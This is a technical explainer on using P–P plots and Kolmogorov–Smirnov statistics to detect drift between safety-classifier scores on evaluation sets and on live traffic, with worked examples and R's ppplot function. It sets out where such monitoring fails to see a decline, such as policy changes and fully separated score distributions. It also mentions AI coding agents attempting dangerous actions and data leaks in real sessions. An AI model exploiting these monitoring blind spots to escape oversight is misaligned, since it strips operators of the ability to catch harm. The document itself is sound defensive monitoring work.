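# P–P plots for comparing safety-classifier scores on evaluation sets and live traffic

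## Safety-classifier scores, evaluation sets and live traffic

A probability–probability (P–P) plot compares two collections of numbers by plotting the cumulative distribution of one against that of the other. The curve follows the diagonal if the collections are alike and bends away from it otherwise. Here, the numbers are scores from safety classifiers, the models that screen users' requests to an AI system and the system's replies. A developer typically measures a classifier's error rates on a fixed set of labelled examples, then runs it on live traffic. Because users' requests change and the examples do not, the measured error rates may eventually stop reflecting how the classifier performs on that traffic. Plotting the two sets of scores against each other is an easy way to look for when this happens.

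### Scores and thresholds

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt or reply is to be harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and compares it to an email spam filter. Many safety classifiers are language models. For example, Anthropic monitors the use of Claude with other Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations of its policies. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an application sends every prompt and the model's response to the classifier, then passes or blocks the pair according to the verdict. The stream of these pairs is the live traffic.

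Behind the verdict there is usually a number. A language model that judges a text computes a raw value, called a logit, for every word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to turn these values into a probability. Keep only the logits of the label words, say s for "safe" and u for "unsafe", and rescale them so that the two probabilities add up to one. The score is then

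e^u / (e^s + e^u),

which lies between 0 and 1. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a description of a configurable screening platform, uses the same formula and flags an item when its score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more borderline harm, and raising it spares more harmless items.

Developers choose the threshold in different ways. Many use 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, found that two fine-tuned classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, did best at a threshold of about 0.1. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that gives scores from 0 to 100. One of its two methods for choosing a threshold tries a range of values on a small labelled set and keeps the one that gives the best result. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned some of their classifiers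 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold tuned on one collection suits live traffic only to the extent that the collection resembles that traffic.

### Error rates and the items behind them

A developer needs an evaluation set to learn how often a classifier errs. This is a fixed collection of items that people, or a model they trust, have already labelled as harmful or harmless. If the classifier flags 180 of 200 harmful items and 8 of 800 harmless ones, its recall (the share of harmful items flagged) is 90% and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) is 1%. Raising the threshold for flagging can lower either figure but never raise it, so neither means much on its own.

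Both are averages over particular items, so they can change a great deal when the items change. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a standard test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder one. If a stream of chemistry questions like MMLU's changed so that a tenth of them were like GPQA's, the false-positive rate would rise from 1.5% to about 4% without any change to the classifiers.

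Recall varies in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether an AI coding agent may carry out an action. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The second figure is much less certain because there are so few cases, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt.

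Recall and false-positive rate therefore carry over to deployment only if harmful live items resemble the harmful items in the evaluation set and harmless live items resemble the harmless ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, uses the term "stationarity assumption" for the underlying premise that future inputs will look like those on which the developer calibrated the classifier.

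### Why a decline goes unnoticed

When that assumption fails, there is no visible error. Leong gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80%. It keeps producing scores and verdicts as before, and nobody notices the drop until someone supplies the correct labels, which may take days or weeks.

Live traffic often has no labels. Sandoval and Topcu treat labelling by people or by a separate language model as feasible offline but impractical for every live item. Privacy is another obstacle. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that major AI platforms offer settings with zero data retention or restricted human review, under which an operator can see what the classifier decides but not whether the decision is right. Harmful items are also rare. If one live item in a thousand is harmful, reviewers must read 10,000 random items to find about ten,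 which is far too few to estimate recall precisely.

Operators can use substitutes for labels, but each misses some harm. The easiest is to count blocked items, though Sandoval and Topcu observe that this count leaves out harm that the classifier passes. Another is to replace the human reviewer with a stronger model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of its own conversations. It flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% doesn't account for harm that the stronger classifier also missed.

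Faulkner and colleagues tried to predict, without labels for the new items, whether each of a classifier's decisions was correct. One classifier, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, was right 58% of the time on average across thirteen datasets. The best predictor told its right decisions from its wrong ones 84% of the time, on datasets from which it had no examples. For another classifier, Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate predictor did better on only six of the thirteen datasets than trusting every decision.

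Comparing scores is appealing because the classifier already computes one for each item, nobody has to read the text, and a computer can sort thousands of scores in a moment. But the method needs a classifier that reports its scores, and Faulkner and colleagues note that many commercial ones return only a decision.

### Three ways traffic can change

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of change between a model's test data and the data it later receives. An office spam filter can illustrate all three.

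*Covariate shift* occurs when new kinds of input arrive but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, the office opens a branch in Brazil and starts to receive mail in Portuguese. The definition of junk hasn't changed, but the filter was trained on few examples of junk in that language. A shift of this sort affected Anthropic's nuclear classifier. In tests on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. After it was deployed, events in the Middle East led people to discuss news about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations.

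*Label shift* is a change in the fraction of items that are harmful, while the harmful items and the harmless items each look as they did before. A pure label shift doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate, because each is an average within one class, but it does change the fraction of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On an evaluation set that is half harmful, 99% of the items it flags are harmful. On a stream with one harmful item in a thousand, a million items produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of flags are correct. Yet overall accuracy rises from 94.5% to 99.0%, because the classifier is right more often on harmless items and the stream has a larger share of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to check whether recall has fallen or the false-positive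 rate has risen.

Label shift can occur even between two parts of one published dataset. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports that in CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, requests the assistant cannot handle make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture.

*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for the same input. For example, an employee who used to want a newsletter now regards the same newsletter as junk. For safety classifiers, the obvious cause is a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a policy clause that an assistant violates by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one of their two datasets, two classifiers that had learned only from harmful content had recall about twelve percentage points lower on this clause than on the clauses they had trained on.

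Comparing scores cannot detect this last kind of change. A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score whatever the policy is, so if the policy changes and the traffic does not, the distribution of scores stays the same while the error rates change. *Available Guardrails* makes the same point about input data in general, noting that when the mix of inputs is unchanged, comparing old inputs with new ones gives no information for correcting the model.

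Changes in wording, in the share of harmful traffic and in the policy often happen together. For example, a new attack campaign brings unfamiliar wording and raises the harmful share, and the operator may rewrite the policy in response.

### What the scores look like

The evaluation set and live traffic usually differ from the start, because developers enrich evaluation sets with harmful items, since a random sample would contain too few. Of the thirteen public datasets that Faulkner and colleagues assembled, only one consists of ordinary benign requests; most of the others centre on harmful requests or attacks. Developers may also choose items because they are difficult. In October 2025, OpenAI published tests of ChatGPT's replies. It had built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates were not representative of average production traffic.

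Live traffic is mostly harmless. OpenAI describes mental-health conversations that raise safety concerns as so rare in ChatGPT that small differences in how it measures them can noticeably change the figures it reports. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues, which guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. This rate is not the harmful share, since it includes false flags and leaves out misses, but it is far below the harmful share of a typical evaluation set. The difference in harmful share between live traffic and evaluation sets is enough by itself to make their score distributions differ.

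The scores of many classifiers also pile up near 0 and 1. This happens easily because the score depends only on the difference u − s, and a difference of 5 already gives a score of 0.993, while −5 gives 0.007. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one set of test prompts with 90% to 100% confidence, which means scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. This left almost no room to adjust the threshold, and the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall when the developers limited false positives to 1%. A version that gave only a label, without the reasoning, had scores that were much less concentrated at the extremes.

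A P–P plot compares two sets of scores using their cumulative distribution functions, or CDFs. For each value z, the CDF gives the fraction of scores at or below z. For the five scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.97, the CDF is 0 at z = 0.01, because no score is that low, and 2/5, or 0.4, at z = 0.05. It rises to 0.6 at z = 0.10, 0.8 at z = 0.60 and 1 at z = 0.97, and is flat between scores. The graph rises by a fifth at each score, and with thousands of scores the steps are so small that it looks like a smooth curve. If a classifier's scores cluster near 0 and 1, the curve rises steeply near 0, stays almost flat across the middle and rises steeply again near 1.

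The CDF also gives the flag rate at every threshold, which is 1 minus the CDF's height just below that threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the five scores, a rate of 0.4, because the CDF's height just below 0.5 is 0.6. Counting blocked items gives the flag rate only for the threshold in use.

F is the CDF of the scores on the evaluation set, and G is the CDF of the scores on live traffic. F and G can differ even if the classifier has not become worse, because a lower share of harmful content changes the scores without changing recall or the false-positive rate. They can also agree when the classifier has become worse, because a change of policy can affect recall and the false-positive rate without changing the scores. We therefore need evidence on three separate questions: whether a P–P plot shows that the evaluation set and live traffic differ, whether it shows how much they differ,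 and whether it shows if the classifier's accuracy has suffered.

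## How a P–P plot of two sets of scores is built and read

A P–P plot combines F, the CDF of the evaluation scores, and G, the CDF of the live scores, in a single curve. Each value z on the score scale gives a point (F(z), G(z)), with F on the horizontal axis and G on the vertical axis. The axes show cumulative proportions, so the scores themselves don't appear on either one. The curve starts at (0, 0), where z is below all the scores, and ends at (1, 1), where z is above them all. It never moves left or down as z rises, because neither CDF can fall.

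Another way to write the curve is G(F⁻¹(p)), where p runs from 0 to 1 and F⁻¹(p) is the lowest score at which F reaches p. At p = 0.5, for example, F⁻¹(p) is the median evaluation score, and the curve's height is the fraction of live scores at or below that median.

*Identifying All Distinct Sample P-P Plots* (Hinloopen and Wagenvoort, 2010) credits the plot to a 1968 paper by the statisticians Wilk and Gnanadesikan. *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance* (Ledwina and Zagdański, 2024) lists several other names for it, including "ordinal dominance curve" and "comparison distribution", and traces the idea back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century.

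### A plot of ten scores

Suppose a classifier gives five evaluation items the scores 0.02, 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, and five live items the scores 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.70. We build the plot by going through all ten scores from lowest to highest. Each live score moves the curve up by a fifth, and each evaluation score moves it right by a fifth.

| Score z | Source | F(z) | G(z) | Gap, G(z) − F(z) |
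|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | live | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | evaluation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | live | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | live | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | evaluation | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | live | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | evaluation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | live | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | evaluation | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | evaluation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Here it is 0.4, and the curve reaches it three times. The KS statistic is also the largest difference in flag rate between the two sets that any threshold could produce. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the classifier flags 80% of the evaluation items (four of five) but only 40% of the live ones (two of five).

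The area under the curve is another common summary. The curve moves right by 1/5 at each evaluation score, and its height along that step is the fraction of live scores below that evaluation score. The heights are 1/5, 3/5, 4/5, 1 and 1, so the area is 18/25, or 0.72. This is also the chance that a random live score is below a random evaluation score, since the live score is lower in 18 of the 25 possible pairs. An area of 0.5 means that neither set tends to have lower scores.

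Hinloopen and Wagenvoort describe other ways to reduce the plot to one number. The Kuiper test adds the largest gap above the diagonal to the largest gap below it, and the Fisz–Cramér–von Mises test adds up the gaps, or their squares, at every score.

### Reading the shape

If F and G are equal, the curve is the diagonal. If the curve lies above the diagonal, live scores run lower than evaluation scores, and the classifier flags a smaller share of live traffic than of the evaluation set at any threshold. We expect this shape when harmful content makes up a much larger share of the evaluation set than of live traffic. A curve below the diagonal means live scores run higher. Some authors swap the axes, which reverses these two readings, so it helps to check the axis labels first.

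The curve passes through the centre of the plot, (½, ½), when the two medians are equal. In the ten-score example, its height at p = 0.5 is 0.8, well above the centre, because four of the five live scores are below the median evaluation score of 0.40.

The slope of the curve shows where on the score scale the two sets differ. A small increase in z moves the point on the curve right by the fraction of evaluation scores in that small range, and up by the fraction of live scores in it. The slope is the ratio of the live density to the evaluation density at that score. A slope of 2 means that such scores are twice as common in live traffic as in the evaluation set, and a slope of 1 means they are equally common, even if the curve is far from the diagonal there. The distance from the diagonal is a running total of the differences at lower scores, so a large gap at a score of 0.6 may be entirely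 due to differences below 0.1.

Dewan and Kochar (2013), in *Some New Applications of P–P Plots*, prove that if the curve's slope keeps falling from left to right, then the higher a score is, the rarer it is in live traffic relative to the evaluation set.

An S-shaped curve, which crosses the diagonal in the middle of the plot, means the distributions differ in spread. Suppose the evaluation scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perhaps because the developer chose difficult items. In live traffic, 40% of scores are below 0.2, 20% are between 0.2 and 0.8, and 40% are above 0.8, with an even spread inside each range. The curve rises with slope 2 to (0.2, 0.4), continues with slope 1/3 to (0.8, 0.6), and finishes with slope 2. If the live scores were bunched in the middle instead, the curve would start below the diagonal and finish above it.

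The area under this S-shaped curve is exactly 0.5, the same as for two identical distributions, because the part above the diagonal cancels the part below. The area is therefore not safe to use on its own. The KS statistic is 0.2, and the difference between the distributions would matter to anyone choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier flags 80% of the evaluation set and 60% of live traffic, while at 0.8 it flags 20% and 40%.

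### The same curve as an ROC curve

Developers often judge a classifier by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of positive items that score above a threshold) against the false-positive rate (the share of negative items that do) for each threshold. Usually the positives are harmful items and the negatives are harmless ones.

A P–P plot is an ROC curve for a different task, guessing from an item's score whether it came from live traffic or the evaluation set. If live items are the positives and the guess is "live" whenever the score is above z, the true-positive rate is 1 − G(z) and the false-positive rate is 1 − F(z). These are the P–P coordinates subtracted from 1, so rotating the P–P plot by 180 degrees gives the ROC curve. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025), in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence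 data*, set out this identity for ecologists and geologists, who use ROC curves to judge maps of where a species or a mineral is likely to be.

In the ten-score example, live scores run lower, so the better rule is to guess "live" when the score is at or below z. The ROC curve of that rule is the P–P curve itself, with an area of 0.72. The best cut is where the gap is largest. Guessing "live" at or below 0.05 is right for three of the five live items and four of the five evaluation items, or 70% overall. With equal numbers of live and evaluation items, the best accuracy a single cut can achieve is (1 + KS)/2, which ranges from 50%, the same as tossing a coin, when the KS statistic is 0 to 100% when it is 1.

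A large area under the ROC curve means that the classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones well, if those are the two groups being compared. When the curve instead compares live items with evaluation items, a large area suggests that the evaluation set may not resemble the traffic, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can recognise harm.

### Changing the score scale

Applying the same strictly increasing function h to both sets of scores leaves the P–P plot unchanged. A score x is at or below z exactly when h(x) is at or below h(z), so the fraction of transformed evaluation scores at or below h(z) is still F(z), and the fraction of transformed live scores at or below h(z) is still G(z).

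The P–P plot is therefore the same whether a developer uses probabilities between 0 and 1, the same probabilities as percentages, or the logit differences u − s from which the classifier computes them. The KS statistic and the area don't change either; *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points this out for the KS test. A Q–Q plot pairs equal quantiles of the two distributions in units of the score, so it would look different on each scale.

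In 1995 the statistician Holmgren argued that a P–P plot contains all the information needed for comparisons that ignore the scale of measurement. Dewan and Kochar use normal distributions to explain the problem with a more familiar method, comparing means. By their formula, if both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 1, a random value from the higher distribution exceeds a random value from the lower one 76% of the time. If the standard deviations are 4 and the means differ by 2, this happens only 64% of the time, because the distributions overlap more even though the difference in means has doubled.

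At least for continuous scores, Holmgren's claim follows from replacing every score, live or evaluation, with the fraction of evaluation scores at or below it. This replacement is an increasing function of the score (it is F), so any comparison that doesn't depend on the scale must give the same result before and after. After the replacement, the evaluation scores are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the CDF of the live scores is the P–P curve. The result can therefore depend only on the curve.

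A developer who runs two classifiers on the same traffic, one with scores from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100, can draw both P–P curves on the same axes. However, the plot doesn't show how far apart scores are in their original units, so once two distributions no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the curve.

The result holds only if both sets of scores go through the same function. Suppose a new version of a classifier outputs the square of the old version's score. It ranks items exactly as before, and it flags the same items if the developer also squares the threshold. If the five evaluation items from the example then turn up in live traffic, the new version scores them 0.0004, 0.01, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.9025. Plotting these against the old evaluation scores gives a KS statistic of 0.4, as large as in the original example, even though the items are identical. A developer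 should rescore the evaluation set after any change to the classifier, including a change to its prompt or to the formula for its score.

### Tied scores

Real scores often tie, because software rounds them or because the classifier gives many items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. Three equal live scores move the curve up three steps at once, and three equal evaluation scores move it right three steps. When a live score equals an evaluation score, the curve moves up and right together, and the data don't determine its path between the points before and after the tie. Baddeley and colleagues note that the common practice for ROC curves is to join these points with a straight line. The area under the curve then counts each tied pair as half.

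The choice between straight lines and steps matters most for classifiers with very few distinct scores. Suppose a classifier gives only scores of 0 and 1, and that 60% of evaluation scores and 90% of live scores are 0. Apart from the two corners, the plot has a single point, at (0.6, 0.9). Connecting the points with straight lines gives an area under the plot of 0.65. A program that draws steps may instead run along the bottom of the plot as far as 0.6 and then jump to 0.9, giving an area of 0.36. A reader could conclude from the stretch along the bottom that live scores are higher, when they are lower. The KS statistic avoids the problem if the program measures gaps only at scores that occur, and here it is 0.3.

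### How large a gap can arise by chance

Two samples from the same distribution almost never give a perfect diagonal. With five scores on each side and no ties, there are 252 possible P–P plots, one for each ordering of five steps up and five steps right. If F and G are equal, all 252 are equally likely. Only 32 of them stay within 0.2 of the diagonal, and the other 220 have a gap of at least 0.4. A gap at least as large as the one in the ten-score example would therefore appear 87% of the time even if the distribution had not changed.

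For larger samples there is a simple formula. With m evaluation scores and n live scores, all independent, the largest gap exceeds

1.358 · √((m + n)/(mn))

about 5% of the time when F and G are equal. MIT's *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015), a set of course notes, proves the theorem behind it. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the common distribution as long as it is continuous. Ties only make a false alarm less likely, so in large samples the 5% becomes an upper limit.

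The plot can show this with two lines parallel to the diagonal, one above it and one below, each at this vertical distance from it. A curve that leaves the band between them is evidence that the distributions differ. The distance is 0.192 with 100 scores on each side, 0.061 with 1,000 and 0.019 with 10,000. Making the band ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many scores. The smaller sample limits how narrow the band can get. With an evaluation set of 1,000 items, the distance stays at about 0.043 even if the developer collects a million live scores.

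The formula is an approximation for large samples. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (2021), a paper on the KS test, quotes an early warning from the statistician Hodges that it is "highly inaccurate" for samples of 12 to 18, and describes how to compute the exact probabilities. The KS statistic also takes few distinct values in small samples. According to the MIT notes, a test at the 5% level with 20 scores in each set has an actual false-alarm rate of 3.35%, because the next possible value would raise the rate above 8%.

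A curve outside the band shows that the two sets of scores differ, but the difference may be unimportant. With 10,000 scores in each set, a difference of two percentage points in the flag rate is enough to put the curve outside the band. The share of harmful examples usually differs between the evaluation set and live traffic from the start, so the curve will often be outside the band on the first day of deployment.

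### Repeated looks and correlated sessions

The 5% figure applies to a single comparison. A developer who draws a fresh sample of traffic every day risks a false alarm every day. If the daily comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 79%. (They are not quite independent if they all use the same evaluation scores, so the true figure is different.)

Repeatedly testing a sample as it grows causes a similar problem. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes researchers who recompute a test after each new observation and stop as soon as the result is significant. The final sample size then depends on the data, which the usual calculation doesn't allow for. If both samples keep growing and the developer checks after every new score, the curve is certain to leave the 5% band eventually, even if F and G are equal.

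One solution is a wider band that holds at every sample size at once. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) gives a KS test that uses such a band. With t scores on each side, its limit shrinks roughly like √(log log t / t), only slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√t. The chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below the level the developer chose, and the test will eventually detect any difference between the distributions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies such bands to software releases and adds a rule for stopping once the two distributions are similar enough for the developer's purposes.

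Protecting a test against repeated looks at the data makes it less sensitive. *Betting on Bets* (2026) adapted another KS-type test that allows continuous checking but rejected it as uncompetitive because its limits were generally very conservative.

The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, but live scores often aren't. One user may send ten similar messages in a session, and an automated script may send thousands. As an extreme case, suppose a developer has 10,000 independent evaluation scores and 10,000 live scores, but the live scores come from 1,000 sessions of ten messages each, and every message in a session gets the same score. The live sample contains only as much information as 1,000 independent scores, so the correct distance for the band is 0.045, but the formula with n = 10,000 gives 0.019. A gap of 0.03 would then look like clear evidence of a change, even though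 chance could easily produce it.

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen message from each session. This changes what the plot compares, because a session of one message then counts as much as a session of fifty. A developer who wants every message to count can instead estimate the band by repeatedly resampling whole sessions and recording how much the curve varies.

### The ppplot function in R

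R, a free programming language for statistics, has had a built-in function for drawing P–P plots, ppplot, since version 4.6.0. The R Project (2026) announced the function in its developers' log in February 2026, and Jumping Rivers' *What's new in R 4.6.0?* (2026) gave the version's release date as 24 April. The command ppplot(evaluation, live) puts F on the horizontal axis and G on the vertical axis, and draws the curve as steps.

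R's function doesn't draw a band by default, but adding conf.level = 0.95 produces one. This band surrounds a smooth estimate of the curve and is valid only if a particular model of the two distributions is correct. It differs from the chance band around the diagonal, which shows where the curve would probably stay if F and G were equal.

The model behind ppplot assumes that F and G would be shifted copies of each other after some increasing transformation of the scores. The transformation can remain unknown because it wouldn't change the P–P plot. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) uses the same approach for medical tests, choosing a formula for the ROC curve while assuming very little about the distribution of the test results. Under a simple location shift, G would have the same shape as F but sit higher or lower on the original score scale. Hothorn and Hornik (2026), in the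 talk *stats::free1way()*, call that model inappropriate for bounded scales, such as the scale from 0 to 1 on which patients in a trial rated neck pain. Classifier scores have the same problem, because a score of 0.97 can't rise by 0.1.

The user does have to choose the shape of the distributions after the transformation. The default is the logistic distribution, which gives

log(G(z)/(1 − G(z))) = log(F(z)/(1 − F(z))) − δ,

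where δ is the size of the shift and is positive when live scores run higher. In other words, the odds that a live score is at or below z are a fixed multiple of the odds for an evaluation score, whatever z is. If the multiple is 3, δ is about −1.1, and the curve passes through (0.1, 0.25), (0.5, 0.75) and (0.9, 0.96). One number determines the whole curve. To draw the band, Hothorn and Hornik (2026), in *Semiparametrically Efficient Population and Permutation Inference in Distribution-free Stratified K-sample Oneway Layouts*, compute a confidence interval for δ and plot the curves for its two ends. R Project's *Distribution-free Inference in a Stratified One-Way Layout*, the help page for the function that estimates δ, offers three alternatives to the logistic distribution. One of them, for instance, makes 1 − G a power of 1 − F.

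A model with a single shift can't reproduce an S-shaped curve, because its own curve stays on one side of the diagonal unless δ is 0. In the earlier example, where live scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, the logistic model's estimate of δ would be 0. The band would surround the diagonal, and a developer who looked only at the band would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the steps would show a gap of 0.2 on each side of the centre. R Project's *Probability-probability Plots*, the help page for ppplot, warns that large deviations of the steps from the smooth curve mean that the model doesn't fit. It illustrates this with two normal samples that differ in both average and spread.

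The logistic model can also fail when only the harmful share changes. Suppose a classifier scores every harmful item above every harmless one, and harmful items make up half of the evaluation set but a tenth of live traffic. If the scores within each class have the same distribution in both sets, the true curve consists of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.9) and from there to (1, 1). The model requires the odds of the curve's height to be the same multiple of the odds of p everywhere, but here the multiple is about 2.5 at p = 0.25 and 9 at p = 0.5.

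R can also report an area under the curve, but it calculates the area from δ, so the result is only as accurate as the model. Counting pairs, as in the 18 out of 25 above, gives the area without a model.

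## Why the curve stops moving once two distributions separate

Suppose a classifier scores five evaluation items 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. In March, five live items score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. In April, five live items score 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the live items in March and all of them in April, yet the P–P plots for the two months are identical.

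To draw either plot, we go through the ten scores from lowest to highest. The five evaluation scores come first, and each moves the curve right by a fifth, along the bottom edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0). G stays at 0 because no live score is that low. The five live scores come next, and each moves the curve up by a fifth, along the right edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1), while F stays at 1.

Between the highest evaluation score and the lowest live score, neither CDF changes, so the curve stays at the corner (1, 0). The gap between these scores is 0.02 in March and 0.77 in April, but its width doesn't affect the plot. This is true for samples of any size. If every live score is below every evaluation score, the curve goes up the left edge and then along the top.

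### What the plot still shows

When two distributions don't overlap, a P–P plot still shows clearly that they differ, but it gives little other information about them. With five scores on each side, only two of the 252 possible orderings are completely separated, one with all the live scores higher and one with all the evaluation scores higher. If F and G were equal, complete separation would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. With ten scores on each side, the chance is about 1 in 92,000.

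The direction of the difference is also plain from which edges the curve follows.

Once the two distributions separate, the curve no longer shows how far apart they are or what shape each one has. Suppose that in May the live scores are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.97 and 0.99. A group of very high scores has appeared, which might well be the first sign of an attack campaign, but the curve is the same as in March and April because all five scores are still above 0.08. The curve won't show any further drift until some live scores fall back among the evaluation scores.

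To recover the shapes, Fisher (1983), in *Graphical Methods in Nonparametric Statistics*, recommends subtracting each sample's median from its scores and dividing by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the sample, before drawing the plot. He does this because differences in location or scale may conceal other effects on a P–P plot. The adjusted plot compares only the shapes, so it removes the shift that a developer probably wanted to measure. The adjustment is also impossible for some classifiers, because the interquartile range is 0 if three quarters of the scores round to 0.

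### Two normal distributions moving apart

Score distributions usually overlap a little even when they are far apart, so it helps to see how the curve approaches the edges. Let the evaluation scores be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the live scores be normally distributed with mean δ and the same standard deviation. We can treat these as log-odds scores, which, like a normal distribution, have no upper or lower limit.

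If Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution, then F(z) = Φ(z) and G(z) = Φ(z − δ). The curve reaches the horizontal position p at the score z = Φ⁻¹(p), where its height is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ).

According to the R Project, R's function for estimating a shift offers the normal distribution as an alternative to the logistic one, so it can fit exactly this curve.

For a positive δ the curve lies below the diagonal, and the gap at the score z is Φ(z) − Φ(z − δ). As z rises, the gap grows for as long as evaluation scores are more common than live scores at that point. This stops halfway between the two means, at z = δ/2, so the largest gap is

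Φ(δ/2) − Φ(−δ/2) = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1.

The difference between a random live score and a random evaluation score is also normal, with mean δ and standard deviation √2. The live score is therefore higher with probability Φ(δ/√2), which is also the area above the curve. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs we expect to be out of order, with the evaluation score higher, among the million pairs formed by 1,000 live scores and 1,000 evaluation scores.

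| Shift δ | Largest gap | Chance that the live score is higher | Expected pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 239,750 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.921 | 78,650 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.9977 | 2,339 |
| 6 | 0.9973 | 0.99999 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.99999999 | 0.008 |

Increasing the shift δ from 0 to 2 opens a gap of 0.683, but increasing it from 6 to 8 adds less than 0.003. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, the curve for δ = 6 passes between one and two pixels from the corner, so a reader could not tell it from the curve for δ = 8.

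At δ = 8, even a computer comparing the exact curves could almost never distinguish this shift from a larger one. We expect only 0.008 pairs out of order, so the chance of finding any is at most 0.8%. More than 99% of such samples give the same staircase, 1,000 steps right followed by 1,000 steps up, and a larger shift almost always gives that staircase too. Smaller samples tend to separate completely at smaller shifts. With 100 scores on each side, at least 89% of samples are completely separated at δ = 6.

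How quickly the gap approaches 1 depends on the tails of the distributions. Fisher illustrates P–P plots with the Cauchy distribution, which looks like the normal distribution in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. For two Cauchy distributions of unit scale, the largest gap is (2/π) · arctan(δ/2). This is 0.5 at δ = 2 and 0.84 at δ = 8. It doesn't reach 0.9973, the value for normal distributions at δ = 6, until δ is about 470. A classifier with occasional extreme scores in both sets would therefore have a curve that keeps moving at larger separations.

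### Only the order of the scores matters

We build the P–P plot by sorting the pooled scores, and each step of the curve depends only on whether the next score is from live traffic or the evaluation set. However far a score moves, the plot changes only if that score passes one from the other set. Once the sets have separated, moving them further apart doesn't change the sequence of live and evaluation scores, so the curve stays the same.

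Changing both sets of scores from probabilities to log-odds can't help, since it leaves every P–P plot unchanged.

Summarising the plot differently doesn't help either. *A K-sample Homogeneity Test based on the Quantification of the p-p Plot* (Hinloopen, Wagenvoort and van Marrewijk, 2008) proposes an index equal to the whole area between the curve and the diagonal, multiplied by a factor that allows for the sample sizes. For two samples of n scores each, without ties, the index can't exceed √(n/8). With 20 scores in each sample, the maximum is 1.58, about twice the paper's critical value of 0.75 for a test at the 1% level. Once two samples of this size separate, the index is strong evidence that they differ, but it stays at 1.58 however far apart they are.

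Ledwina and Zagdański divide the gap at each p by √(p(1 − p)), which magnifies differences near the two ends of the plot and can make small differences in the tails much easier to see while the distributions overlap. But if every live score is above every evaluation score, the magnified gap is √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.9, it is 3 no matter how far apart the two sets of scores are.

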